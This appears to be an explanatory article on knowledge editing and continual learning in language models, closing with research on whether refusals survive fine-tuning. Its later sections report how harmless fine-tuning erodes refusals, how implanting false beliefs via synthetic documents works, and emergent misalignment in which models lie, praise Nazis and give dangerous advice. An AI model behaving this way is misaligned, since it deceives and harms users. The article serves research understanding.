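The benchmark also tests whether an edit leaves other facts about the same subject alone. Giving the musician Prince a new brother, for example, shouldn't change who his mother is. Of the questions about such facts that GPT-2 had answered correctly before editing, the edited versions answered 34% to 39% correctly, depending on the method. They nearly always handled questions that called the subject by another name. Overall, weight editing averaged between 38% and 66%, and writing "Imagine that..." and the new fact in the prompt did better.

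These were small models, and Cohen and colleagues found that ROME worked better on larger ones. But *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), which uses the same question with Keir Starmer as prime minister, still reports failures in multi-step reasoning when new information conflicts with what a model learned before.

### Damage from repeated edits

A deployed model would need thousands of edits, and their side effects add up. Suppose each edit shifts the response to some unrelated key by 1% of a full correction, in a random direction. After 1,000 edits, the total shift is about 0.01 × √1000, or 32% of a full correction. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the damage to the directions of activity that each table of weights amplifies much more than others. General abilities depend heavily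 on these dominant directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them.

How quickly repeated edits break a model depends on the editing method and the kind of fact. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Llama models scored zero on general knowledge and arithmetic problems after 100 successive medical edits with MEMIT, and some produced random punctuation. AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge, preserved most abilities. But *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that AlphaEdit also fails after about 2,000 edits.

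That work also finds that models still work after 10,000 edits if the editor applies them all at once. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), however, reports substantial damage from thousands of simultaneous edits with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Both studies included sentiment classification in their tests, so the choice of test can't fully explain the conflict, which may come from the models or settings.

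Claims that a new method solves the problem have not held up well in later tests. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reported that its method, MOSE, preserved general abilities. *ManiEdit* (2026) then tested MOSE on facts written as free text, and accuracy on three language tasks fell to nearly zero by 500 edits. ManiEdit's own method kept performance close to the original model's in that test, but no competing paper has yet tested it in the same way. *EngramEdit* (2026) leaves most of the network unchanged by editing a separate memory component, and reports keeping over 96% of general ability after 5,000 edits.

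Some standard measures miss failures. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that the editing method MEND succeeded on 51.5% of 1,000 edits when scored by the probabilities of the answers, but on 1.8% when the model had to write the answer itself. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested five pairings of a model and an editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of them had fallen to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while the measured success of the edits was still 100%.

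Anand also looked for damage that an exam would miss. He gave models passages that contradicted facts they had learned and measured how strongly they favoured their own answer over the passage's. This preference normally varies a lot from fact to fact. After 1,000 careful LoRA edits to a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, its MMLU score was unchanged, but the variation across unedited facts had shrunk by 36%. Anand concludes that the model had become worse at judging which documents to trust. The paper is a single-author preprint and its clearest result comes from one small model, but the finding is a reason not to treat a stable exam score as proof that an update was harmless.

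### New facts and invented answers

Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts can make a model invent more answers to other questions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) trained models on questions and answers, varying the share of answers that the model did not already know. The models learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones, and their invented answers to other questions increased linearly as they learned the unknown ones. This fits Kang, Wallace and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar questions can teach a model to guess. Stopping training early can therefore limit the damage, but the model then doesn't learn the new facts.

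A model may also bring up new facts where they aren't relevant. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. For example, a model that has just learned about the speaker might mention it when someone asks for a dessert or a good birthday present.

So a model trained on a new fact can repeat its words where they don't belong, yet fail to draw the conclusions that follow from it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning models on new information with giving it to them in the prompt, using invented information that they could not have met in pretraining. Generalisation from fine-tuning could be surprisingly narrow, and in some cases the models drew more of the right conclusions from the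 prompt.

The remedy is to have the model read the information in context and work out some consequences, which the developer then adds to the training data. From "the strawberry is a wireless speaker", for example, the model might infer that the strawberry needs charging and shouldn't get wet. Training on such inferences improved generalisation across the tests. The model does this reasoning once, during training, because a weight update doesn't produce these inferences automatically.

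### How deep can an update go?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took the idea of varied training data much further. They used several methods to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method was AlphaEdit, and another was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact was true. They then trained a LoRA update on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model mentioned the fact too often in unrelated conversations.

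They tested whether the model used the fact in other tasks, whether it kept asserting the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for true statements. AlphaEdit did badly on all three tests. The model trained on documents used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. It mostly kept asserting the fact when told that its training had included something false, and during a four-turn debate with another model. Stating the fact in a prompt also affected the other tasks, but the model usually abandoned the fact when challenged.

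The fact's plausibility mattered a great deal. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed three of the five invented events dated before the model's training data ended and all of those dated after. A probe might be detecting something odd about the synthetic documents, so a detection doesn't prove that the model treats the fact as false.

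These results make it hard to blame shallow edits on the low rank of the update, since LoRA updates are low-rank too. The training target seems to matter more. ROME optimises the continuation of a few prompts about one subject, and the result is close to a patched answer. Training on thousands of documents requires the model to predict text in which the fact has consequences, and the easiest way to do that may be to change something the model uses for many tasks. Slocum and colleagues compared varied documents with paraphrases of a single description and found that variety was a key reason the fact generalised.

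By that standard, an update can revise a concept, at least when the new information is plausible. It probably works mainly by reusing circuits the model already has, though current comparison methods can't rule out new ones. The wireless speaker should be an easy case because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts it. The developer would still have to check the model's performance on the jam recipes, since Slocum and colleagues measured how broadly the model applied the new facts, not how well it kept its older abilities.

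## How can a model learn in use without losing what it knew?

A developer who fine-tunes a model on the "strawberry" speaker wants it to keep its knowledge of jam. But if the training examples are all about the speaker, training does nothing to preserve the weights that the jam recipes depend on. Some methods limit which weights an update can change, or by how much. Others discard the update after use, and still others store notes without changing the weights.

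### Why learning one task can erase another

A simple example is a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (0, 1) and the right output is 1. In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the right output is 4. Training on task A has left both weights at 1, which gives the right output for that task.

The developer then trains the network on task B alone. At first the network outputs 2 instead of 4. Because both parts of the input are 1, each training step raises both weights equally. Training ends at weights of (2, 2), which solve task B, but the network now outputs 2 for task A, where the right answer is 1.

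The network could handle both tasks, since weights of (3, 1) solve them both. But task B's examples fit (2, 2) just as well as (3, 1). Training on task B damaged performance on task A because the two inputs overlap. If task B's input had been (1, 0), training on it would have changed only w₁, and task A would have been unaffected.

This is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale. Researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, which also reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The human brain seems to reduce the problem by dividing learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

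### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network that trains for a long time can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new ones.

One cause is that a ReLU unit, which computes max(0, w·x + c), can stop learning. If training pushes c so low that w·x + c is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so the slope is zero and further training doesn't change the unit. As more units reach this state, the network has fewer that can still learn.

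In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of ImageNet categories after another. With standard methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network. To prevent this, the researchers used continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights. Resetting a unit erases what it had learned, so the method chooses units that contribute little.

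### Protecting what the network already knows

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. When the network trains on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θᵢ is a weight, θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after training on task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, called the Fisher information, estimates how much the weight mattered for task A. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's outputs with respect to that weight.

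In the two-weight example, task A's input is (0, 1), so w₁ has no effect on its output. With squared-error loss, F is 0 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. The penalty therefore holds w₂ near 1 and leaves w₁ free to change, and training ends at (3, 1), which solves both tasks.

The method treats each weight separately, so it can miss solutions that change two weights together. Suppose the first task has an input of (1, 1) and a correct output of 2, and the second has an input of (1, 0) and a correct output of 3. The network could solve both tasks by changing its weights from (1, 1) to (3, −1). But both weights mattered equally for the first task, so the penalty discourages changing either. With λ = 1 and a loss of half the squared error, training ends with weights of (2, 1), and the output is wrong by 1 on each task.

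Rehearsal mixes earlier training material into the update. If the two-weight network alternates between examples of both tasks, it finds a solution that works for both in either version of the problem, because the old examples show directly which changes do harm. Rehearsal takes extra computation, and the developer has to choose which old material to include. A company that trained its own model can draw on the original data, but someone who downloads an open model may have to guess what that data contained. Rehearsal also protects only what the old examples cover, whether that is factual knowledge or the model's refusal of dangerous requests.

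A developer can also restrict an update to a small part of the network. Freezing w₂ while training on task B would have taken the two-weight network directly to (3, 1). But it is hard to know which weights to freeze. A press release, AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Improve AI’s Ability to Learn New Tasks Without Sacrificing Performance*, describes CHEEM, a framework for making this choice layer by layer. For each new task, CHEEM can reuse a layer, modify it, skip it or add a new one. The researchers tested it on a vision transformer, which processes images, so the result is weak evidence about language models. A system that keeps separate layers for different tasks also needs a way to identify which task an input belongs to.

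### Learning from the model's own answers

Fine-tuning on example answers trains a model to imitate text that someone else wrote. In on-policy learning, the model writes the answers itself, and training adjusts its weights according to how good they are.

Suppose a question has two right answers, X and Y, and one wrong answer, Z, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning could make the model always right by removing Z and keeping the ratio of X to Y the same, which gives about (0.86, 0.14, 0). Fine-tuning on examples that all answer Y would move the model towards (0, 1, 0), where it is also always right but has changed much more. Researchers often measure such a change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q log(q/p), where p is the old probability of each answer and q is the new one. The divergence is 0.36 for the first model and 2.30 for the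 second.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task. Models forgot more the further they moved from the original, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. They argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

Reinforcement learning needs the model to produce a good answer at least sometimes. A model that has never encountered the speaker is very unlikely to answer that a strawberry is a wireless speaker, so there would be nothing to reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by using the model as its own teacher. One copy has a demonstration in its prompt, and a second copy answers without it. Training moves the second copy's predictions on the text it wrote towards the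 first copy's predictions on the same text. This transfers the ability that the model gains from the demonstration into its weights. Models trained this way forgot less than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and learned the new tasks better.

Methods that keep a model close to its original version can preserve its errors. In the Wikipedia experiment, they struggled to replace outdated facts.

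### Updating the weights for one puzzle

A developer can avoid lasting damage by discarding each update after use. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "fill in the enclosed shapes", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and gets two attempts to match the answer exactly.

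For each puzzle, the method works as follows:

1. Take one of the example pairs out and treat it as a test question, with the other pairs as its examples. Repeat this for each pair.
2. Make more practice puzzles by reordering the examples, rotating or flipping the grids and swapping colours.
3. Train a small LoRA update on these practice puzzles for a few steps.
4. Answer several rotated or flipped versions of the real puzzle, reverse each transformation and choose the two most common answers by a vote.
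5. Discard the update and start the next puzzle from the original weights.

A puzzle with four example pairs gives four practice questions, each holding out a different pair. The other three pairs can appear in six orders, and the puzzle has eight versions under rotation and reflection, so there are 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 practice puzzles even without swapping colours. The researchers used at most 250 per puzzle.

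Before test-time training, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, solved 18.3% of the 400 public test puzzles. Test-time training and voting raised this to 47.1%. Applying the method to another team's fine-tuned model gave 53.0%, and combining that with a system that writes programs gave 61.9%, close to the average human score of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on a set of hidden puzzles.

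The gain from 18.3% to 47.1% includes the voting, so it may overstate the effect of the weight updates. In further tests on 80 puzzles, a smaller model solved 55% fewer puzzles when it trained without the rotations, flips and colour swaps. It solved 38% fewer when it trained on each example pair without the others as context. When all the puzzles shared a single update, it solved 24% fewer, probably because the puzzles look alike but follow different rules. However, the researchers had also used these 80 puzzles to tune the method's settings.

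The method also raised average accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, from 50.5% to 57.8%. The largest gains were on tasks with regular patterns, such as matching brackets. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, perhaps because that task depends on working through steps in order. On this benchmark, a shared update did better than separate ones because the tasks were easy to tell apart and practice on one often helped with another.

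*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's ARC competition, predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their pretraining. Other methods also worked on ARC. Akyürek and colleagues' own comparison lists a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

Discarding the update after each puzzle prevents forgetting from building up and protects plasticity, because every puzzle starts from the same weights. But the system has to train again for every puzzle, and nothing it learns from one carries over to the next.

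### Reading a long text by training on it

A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier token in its context, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) limits these comparisons to a sliding window of the last 8,000 or so tokens. To keep information from further back, its model trains on the text as it reads.

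After each batch of b tokens, the model makes the update

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁),

where ℓₜ is the loss for predicting token t, ∇ℓₜ lists its slopes, and the sum covers the batch. With batches of about 1,000 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. They change only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

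In a small demonstration, an ordinary model with these updates switched on performed only slightly better than one that did not update at all. Tandon and colleagues therefore changed the original training. For each training text, the model updates as it would in use, and the outer training algorithm then adjusts the starting weights to lower the loss during those updates. The aim is to find starting weights that improve quickly as the model reads.

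With 3 billion weights, the model predicted text better than a standard transformer at every context length tested. At 128,000 tokens, it also processed the text 2.7 times as fast. Some of the improvement in prediction appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had made any updates, so it does not all come from remembering the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights need to suit only the text at hand, because later updates will prepare the model for what follows.

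To test exact recall, the researchers hid a pass-key in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. The second row of the table shows how much of the text fits in the sliding window.

| Length of text (tokens) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Pass-keys found with test-time training | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
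| Pass-keys found by a standard transformer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The model found the pass-key about as often as the key would have fallen inside the window by chance, so the updates apparently stored almost none of the keys that had left the window. They may have captured the text's style and subject, which help with prediction, but a standard transformer would be better for a user who needs an exact order number from page 3.

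Training the model is also slow. The outer algorithm has to work out how each starting weight affects all the later updates, so training on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training, took 3.4 times as long as for a standard transformer. The model also trains on its own output once it has written enough to fill a batch, so its mistakes could feed into its weights. Tandon and colleagues found its writing reasonable, but they checked only about 20 samples.

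### Layers that update at different speeds

In a standard transformer, the context changes with every token and the weights never change. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose filling the gap with layers that update at different speeds. Their continuum memory system replaces a feed-forward layer with a chain of them. Each layer ℓ has its own interval C_ℓ, and after every C_ℓ tokens it makes the update

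θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − η_ℓ Σ ∇L(θ_ℓ; xₜ),

where the sum covers the tokens since its last update. If three layers have intervals of 16, 128 and 1,024 tokens, they make 64, 8 and 1 updates over the same 1,024 tokens. The fast layer adapts to the current paragraph and soon overwrites what it learned, while the slow one changes little and retains more. Behrouz and colleagues argue that knowledge lost from a fast layer may survive in a slower one and later return to the fast layer through training.

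The full design, Hope, combines this chain with a module that replaces attention and generates its own learning rates and training targets. The module builds on Titans, an earlier Google design in which a small memory network updates its weights when it predicts an input badly.

In the most relevant experiments, researchers took existing Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights, kept their ordinary attention, and converted their feed-forward layers into layers that update at different speeds. They then trained the converted models on another 15 billion tokens. On three tests of learning new categories in sequence, such as 77 kinds of request from bank customers, the converted models were more accurate than models using elastic weight consolidation and than the same Llama models learning from the prompt alone.

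In another test, the models learned to translate two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. The ordinary model did well when it learned either language alone, but much worse after learning one and then the other. Each added level of memory reduced this loss, and with three added levels the model almost matched the ordinary model's results on single languages.

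Exact recall was again a weakness for the full Hope design, trained from scratch without attention. On one test of finding information in documents, it scored 41.9 against a transformer's 67.3. Hope did better than the transformer on common-sense questions, averaging 58.0% against 53.4% with 1.3 billion weights. But removing the multi-speed layers lowered its score on such questions by less than one percentage point, so most of that lead came from other parts of the design.

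Behrouz and Mirrokni presented the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The experiments support the claim that it mitigates forgetting, but not that it avoids forgetting completely. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". He also warned that when several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

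The changes may not last. In one variant, the faster layers return to their starting weights when their context ends. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning because the model loses what it learned when the context ends.

Keeping a separate set of weights for each user would be costly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay that is optimistic about these methods, notes that companies save money by processing many users' requests together on one shared set of weights. Almost all of Hope's weights can change during a session. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, storing the changed weights would take up to 16 gigabytes per user, or 16 million gigabytes for a million users.

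### Models that write their own training data

Training a model on the consequences of a new fact works better than training it on the bare statement, but someone has to write those consequences down. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which the model does this itself by writing a "self-edit", which contains training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. For a passage about the speaker, a self-edit might state that the strawberry needs charging.

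SEAL uses two loops. In the inner loop, the system fine-tunes the model on a self-edit and then tests the updated model, for example by asking questions about the passage without including it in the prompt. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning uses the test scores as rewards to teach the model to write self-edits that lead to better updates. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) summarises a version of the outer loop in four steps: the model fills in templates for self-edits, and the system applies them, builds a training set from the results, and trains the model on that set.

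After the reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test, rose from 33.5% to 47.0% when it answered without seeing the passage. The model's own training examples also worked better than ones written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. This may be because the reward depends on what helps this particular model learn, and another model has no direct access to that information.

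Unlike changes from test-time training, SEAL's changes can last as long as the developer keeps the new weights. However, scoring each self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a model. A reward based only on questions about the new passage also does not protect older knowledge, so *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, described earlier, adds a penalty for forgetting.

SEAL's self-edits are also narrower than the name suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* notes that a self-edit could be any program, including one that collects new data or changes the software around the model. In practice, both projects limit self-edits to training data and settings, and a fixed procedure updates the weights.

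### Keeping notes around a frozen model

Most products avoid forgetting by leaving the weights alone and changing the text the model receives. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and adds them to the prompt.

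*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes several other ways to manage this text. Chatbots summarise past conversations into a profile and load it at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents read a file of project instructions at the start of every session. When an agent's context fills up, the software compresses hours of work into a few thousand tokens, keeping the main decisions and unfinished tasks. Developers can also train a model to manage its own context. In Context-Folding, the agent handles each subtask in a separate branch and keeps only a short summary, which makes its active context about ten times smaller.

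Adding a note can't damage the weights. Notes can also record exact details, such as order numbers, which the test-time training above failed to retain. But each summary leaves something out, and a skill that takes practice may be hard to write down. The model must also use what it reads, which the open models in Lepori and colleagues' grid tests often failed to do.

*When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory can still replace weight updates for most practical purposes. One reason it gives is that weight updates made in use tend either to cause catastrophic forgetting or to be very small, because a day's work produces so little useful data. By contrast, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning from context probably only recombines representations the model already has, while weight updates could build new ones. The evidence that weight updates do this is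 still limited, because studies of fine-tuning mostly find that it strengthens or redirects existing circuits.

### How close is reliable continual learning?

The public dispute began in June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

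Some optimists expect continual learning without a new algorithm. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that larger systems with better context will become indistinguishable from ones that learn as people do. If he is right, continual learning could arrive gradually in products whose weights never change. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, does expect new algorithms, and thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution.

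In Liu's view, a system that learns as people do has to collect its own training data from new experiences, identify the problem it has to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting old memories. None of the methods above does all of this. In the ARC experiments, people supplied the puzzles and the rules for making practice examples. SEAL generates its own examples, but people choose the passages and the tests. Hope adjusts how strongly it updates, but in its experiments the researchers chose the material and its order. Shibhansh Dohare, who led the work on plasticity, adds that a robot can encounter a far wider range of situations than a system that handles only text.

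The published results support a modest version of the optimists' case. Several methods clearly reduce forgetting, and on-policy training does so without the old data. But the tests of Hope and of test-time training used models with at most 8 billion weights, and mostly covered short sequences of well-defined tasks. They don't show that a model can absorb months of mixed and partly wrong information from its users. Companies may have better unpublished results, as Amodei's remark suggests, but outsiders can't assess them.

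Douglas's prediction has less than three months left to come true. In May 2026, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* still described a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI is furthest behind people. It also argued that the field had spent years on the wrong problems. If so, better scores on standard tests of forgetting may be weak evidence of how soon a model could learn a job.

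Both Transformer and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reported in early 2026 that no leading model updated its weights in use. No developer of a major chatbot appears to have announced a model that does since then, although a company could make the change without saying so. Business customers can order their own updates, for example by fine-tuning Gemini models with LoRA on Google's Vertex AI. But the result is another frozen model, so a company that taught Gemini about the strawberry speaker this way would have to fine-tune again when the next speaker came out.

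## Does safe behaviour survive further learning?

A company that fine-tunes a model on its strawberry speaker wants the model to keep refusing dangerous requests and to remember what it knows about jam. Developers teach models to refuse such requests after pretraining, in a stage often called safety training, and then freeze the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the last-mover advantage, because no later training disturbs what the safety training taught. A model that kept learning in use would lose that advantage.

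Researchers can already study whether safe behaviour survives further learning, because companies let customers fine-tune models after safety training. Experiments have found several kinds of disposition drift, meaning changes in a model's stable tendencies, such as how often it refuses requests.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary data, including Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. After one pass through Alpaca, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies scored 5. This share was higher than before fine-tuning, although nobody had chosen the data to do harm.

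In both models, refusals weakened more easily for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage.

An obvious remedy is rehearsal, which here means mixing examples of refusals into the new training data. Adding 250 such examples to the Alpaca data cut the share of replies rated most harmful from 31.8% to 21.8%. The share was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so the benefit levelled off while the model was still less safe than the original.

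Further training can also weaken refusals in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful training data did. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that training on 100 harmless examples could make refusals collapse, while general ability declined only mildly. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that test-time training on the prompt alone weakened refusals in several smaller models but had little effect on the largest.

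### Why refusals are easy to lose

Training a model on maths problems can affect how it responds to a request for malware, because both are instructions in the same chat format. Every answer in the maths data does what the user asked, so training on it may make the model slightly more likely to comply with any request.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews more specific explanations. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of a reply, or only a small set of weights. Models may also return towards their pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used far more data. The first-token explanation fits Kazei's experiment, in which changing a model's activity just before its first word turned most refusals into answers.

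Guo and colleagues used Fisher information, the estimate of a weight's importance that elastic weight consolidation relies on, and found that refusal depends on only a few directions of change in the weights. On their account, feed-forward layers on the output side turn the network's internal signs of danger into a refusal, and harmless fine-tuning disrupts that step but leaves the signs intact. This would explain why a few safety examples can restore refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that process sound, where fine-tuning suppressed refusal but not the detection of harm.

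The representation of danger has become largely inert, in Lepori and colleagues' terms. A developer could therefore probe the updated network, find that it still represents danger, and be wrongly reassured about a model that no longer refuses.

Restricting the update helps up to a point. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early collapse but protected refusals less as the training data grew. They found the same for a training method that avoids weight settings where small changes raise the loss sharply. The *RefusalGuard* method tries to preserve the pattern of activity behind refusals. It kept many more refusals than ordinary LoRA did, with competitive maths results, but this evidence comes from the paper that proposes the method.

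### Training on insecure code

A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave malicious answers to harmless questions, a stranger effect that they called emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The training data paired requests for Python code with answers containing security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The trained models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

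Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. One kept the same requests but replaced the answers with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second used identical answers, the flawed code cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the answer doesn't imply bad intentions when users ask for flawed code.

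*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeats the experiment on GPT-4o with six benchmarks. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, by 19.5 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and by 13.4 on the researchers' own alignment questions.

The effect varies between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was originally strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study that found none in Qwen3-32B. In the latter paper's own tests of models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, models that were better aligned at the start tended to get worse by a larger amount (correlation −0.60). Some of this could be a statistical artefact, because a model that scores well partly by luck will tend to score lower on the next test even if its alignment hasn't changed.

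### The personas behind it

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that insecure code is only one of many kinds of training data that cause broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

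Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than an example answer, Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that training draws on something the model already contains.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activity at a middle layer into 2.1 million components:

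1. They recorded how active each component was on a set of test questions, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misaligned answers.
4. They weakened the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misalignment went away.

Ten components passed both tests. The strongest usually activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

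Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones, because imitating them helps the model predict those answers, and the model then picks up their other habits too.

A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives a 99% probability that each reply comes from a helpful assistant and a 1% probability that it comes from a malicious character. The assistant puts unrequested flaws into 1% of its code, and the malicious character into 50%. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the probability of the malicious character from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it equally often and the probability would stay at 1%, which matches the control experiment. Real training doesn't apply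 Bayes' rule to a neat list of characters, so this is only an illustration.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting these features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for likely origins of the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

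### How much retraining removes

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 answers containing insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the score down to 0.5%. By the calculation above, 120 good answers could not outweigh 6,000 bad ones, so the quick recovery suggests that the harmful training had mostly changed which character was active and had left the helpful assistant available.

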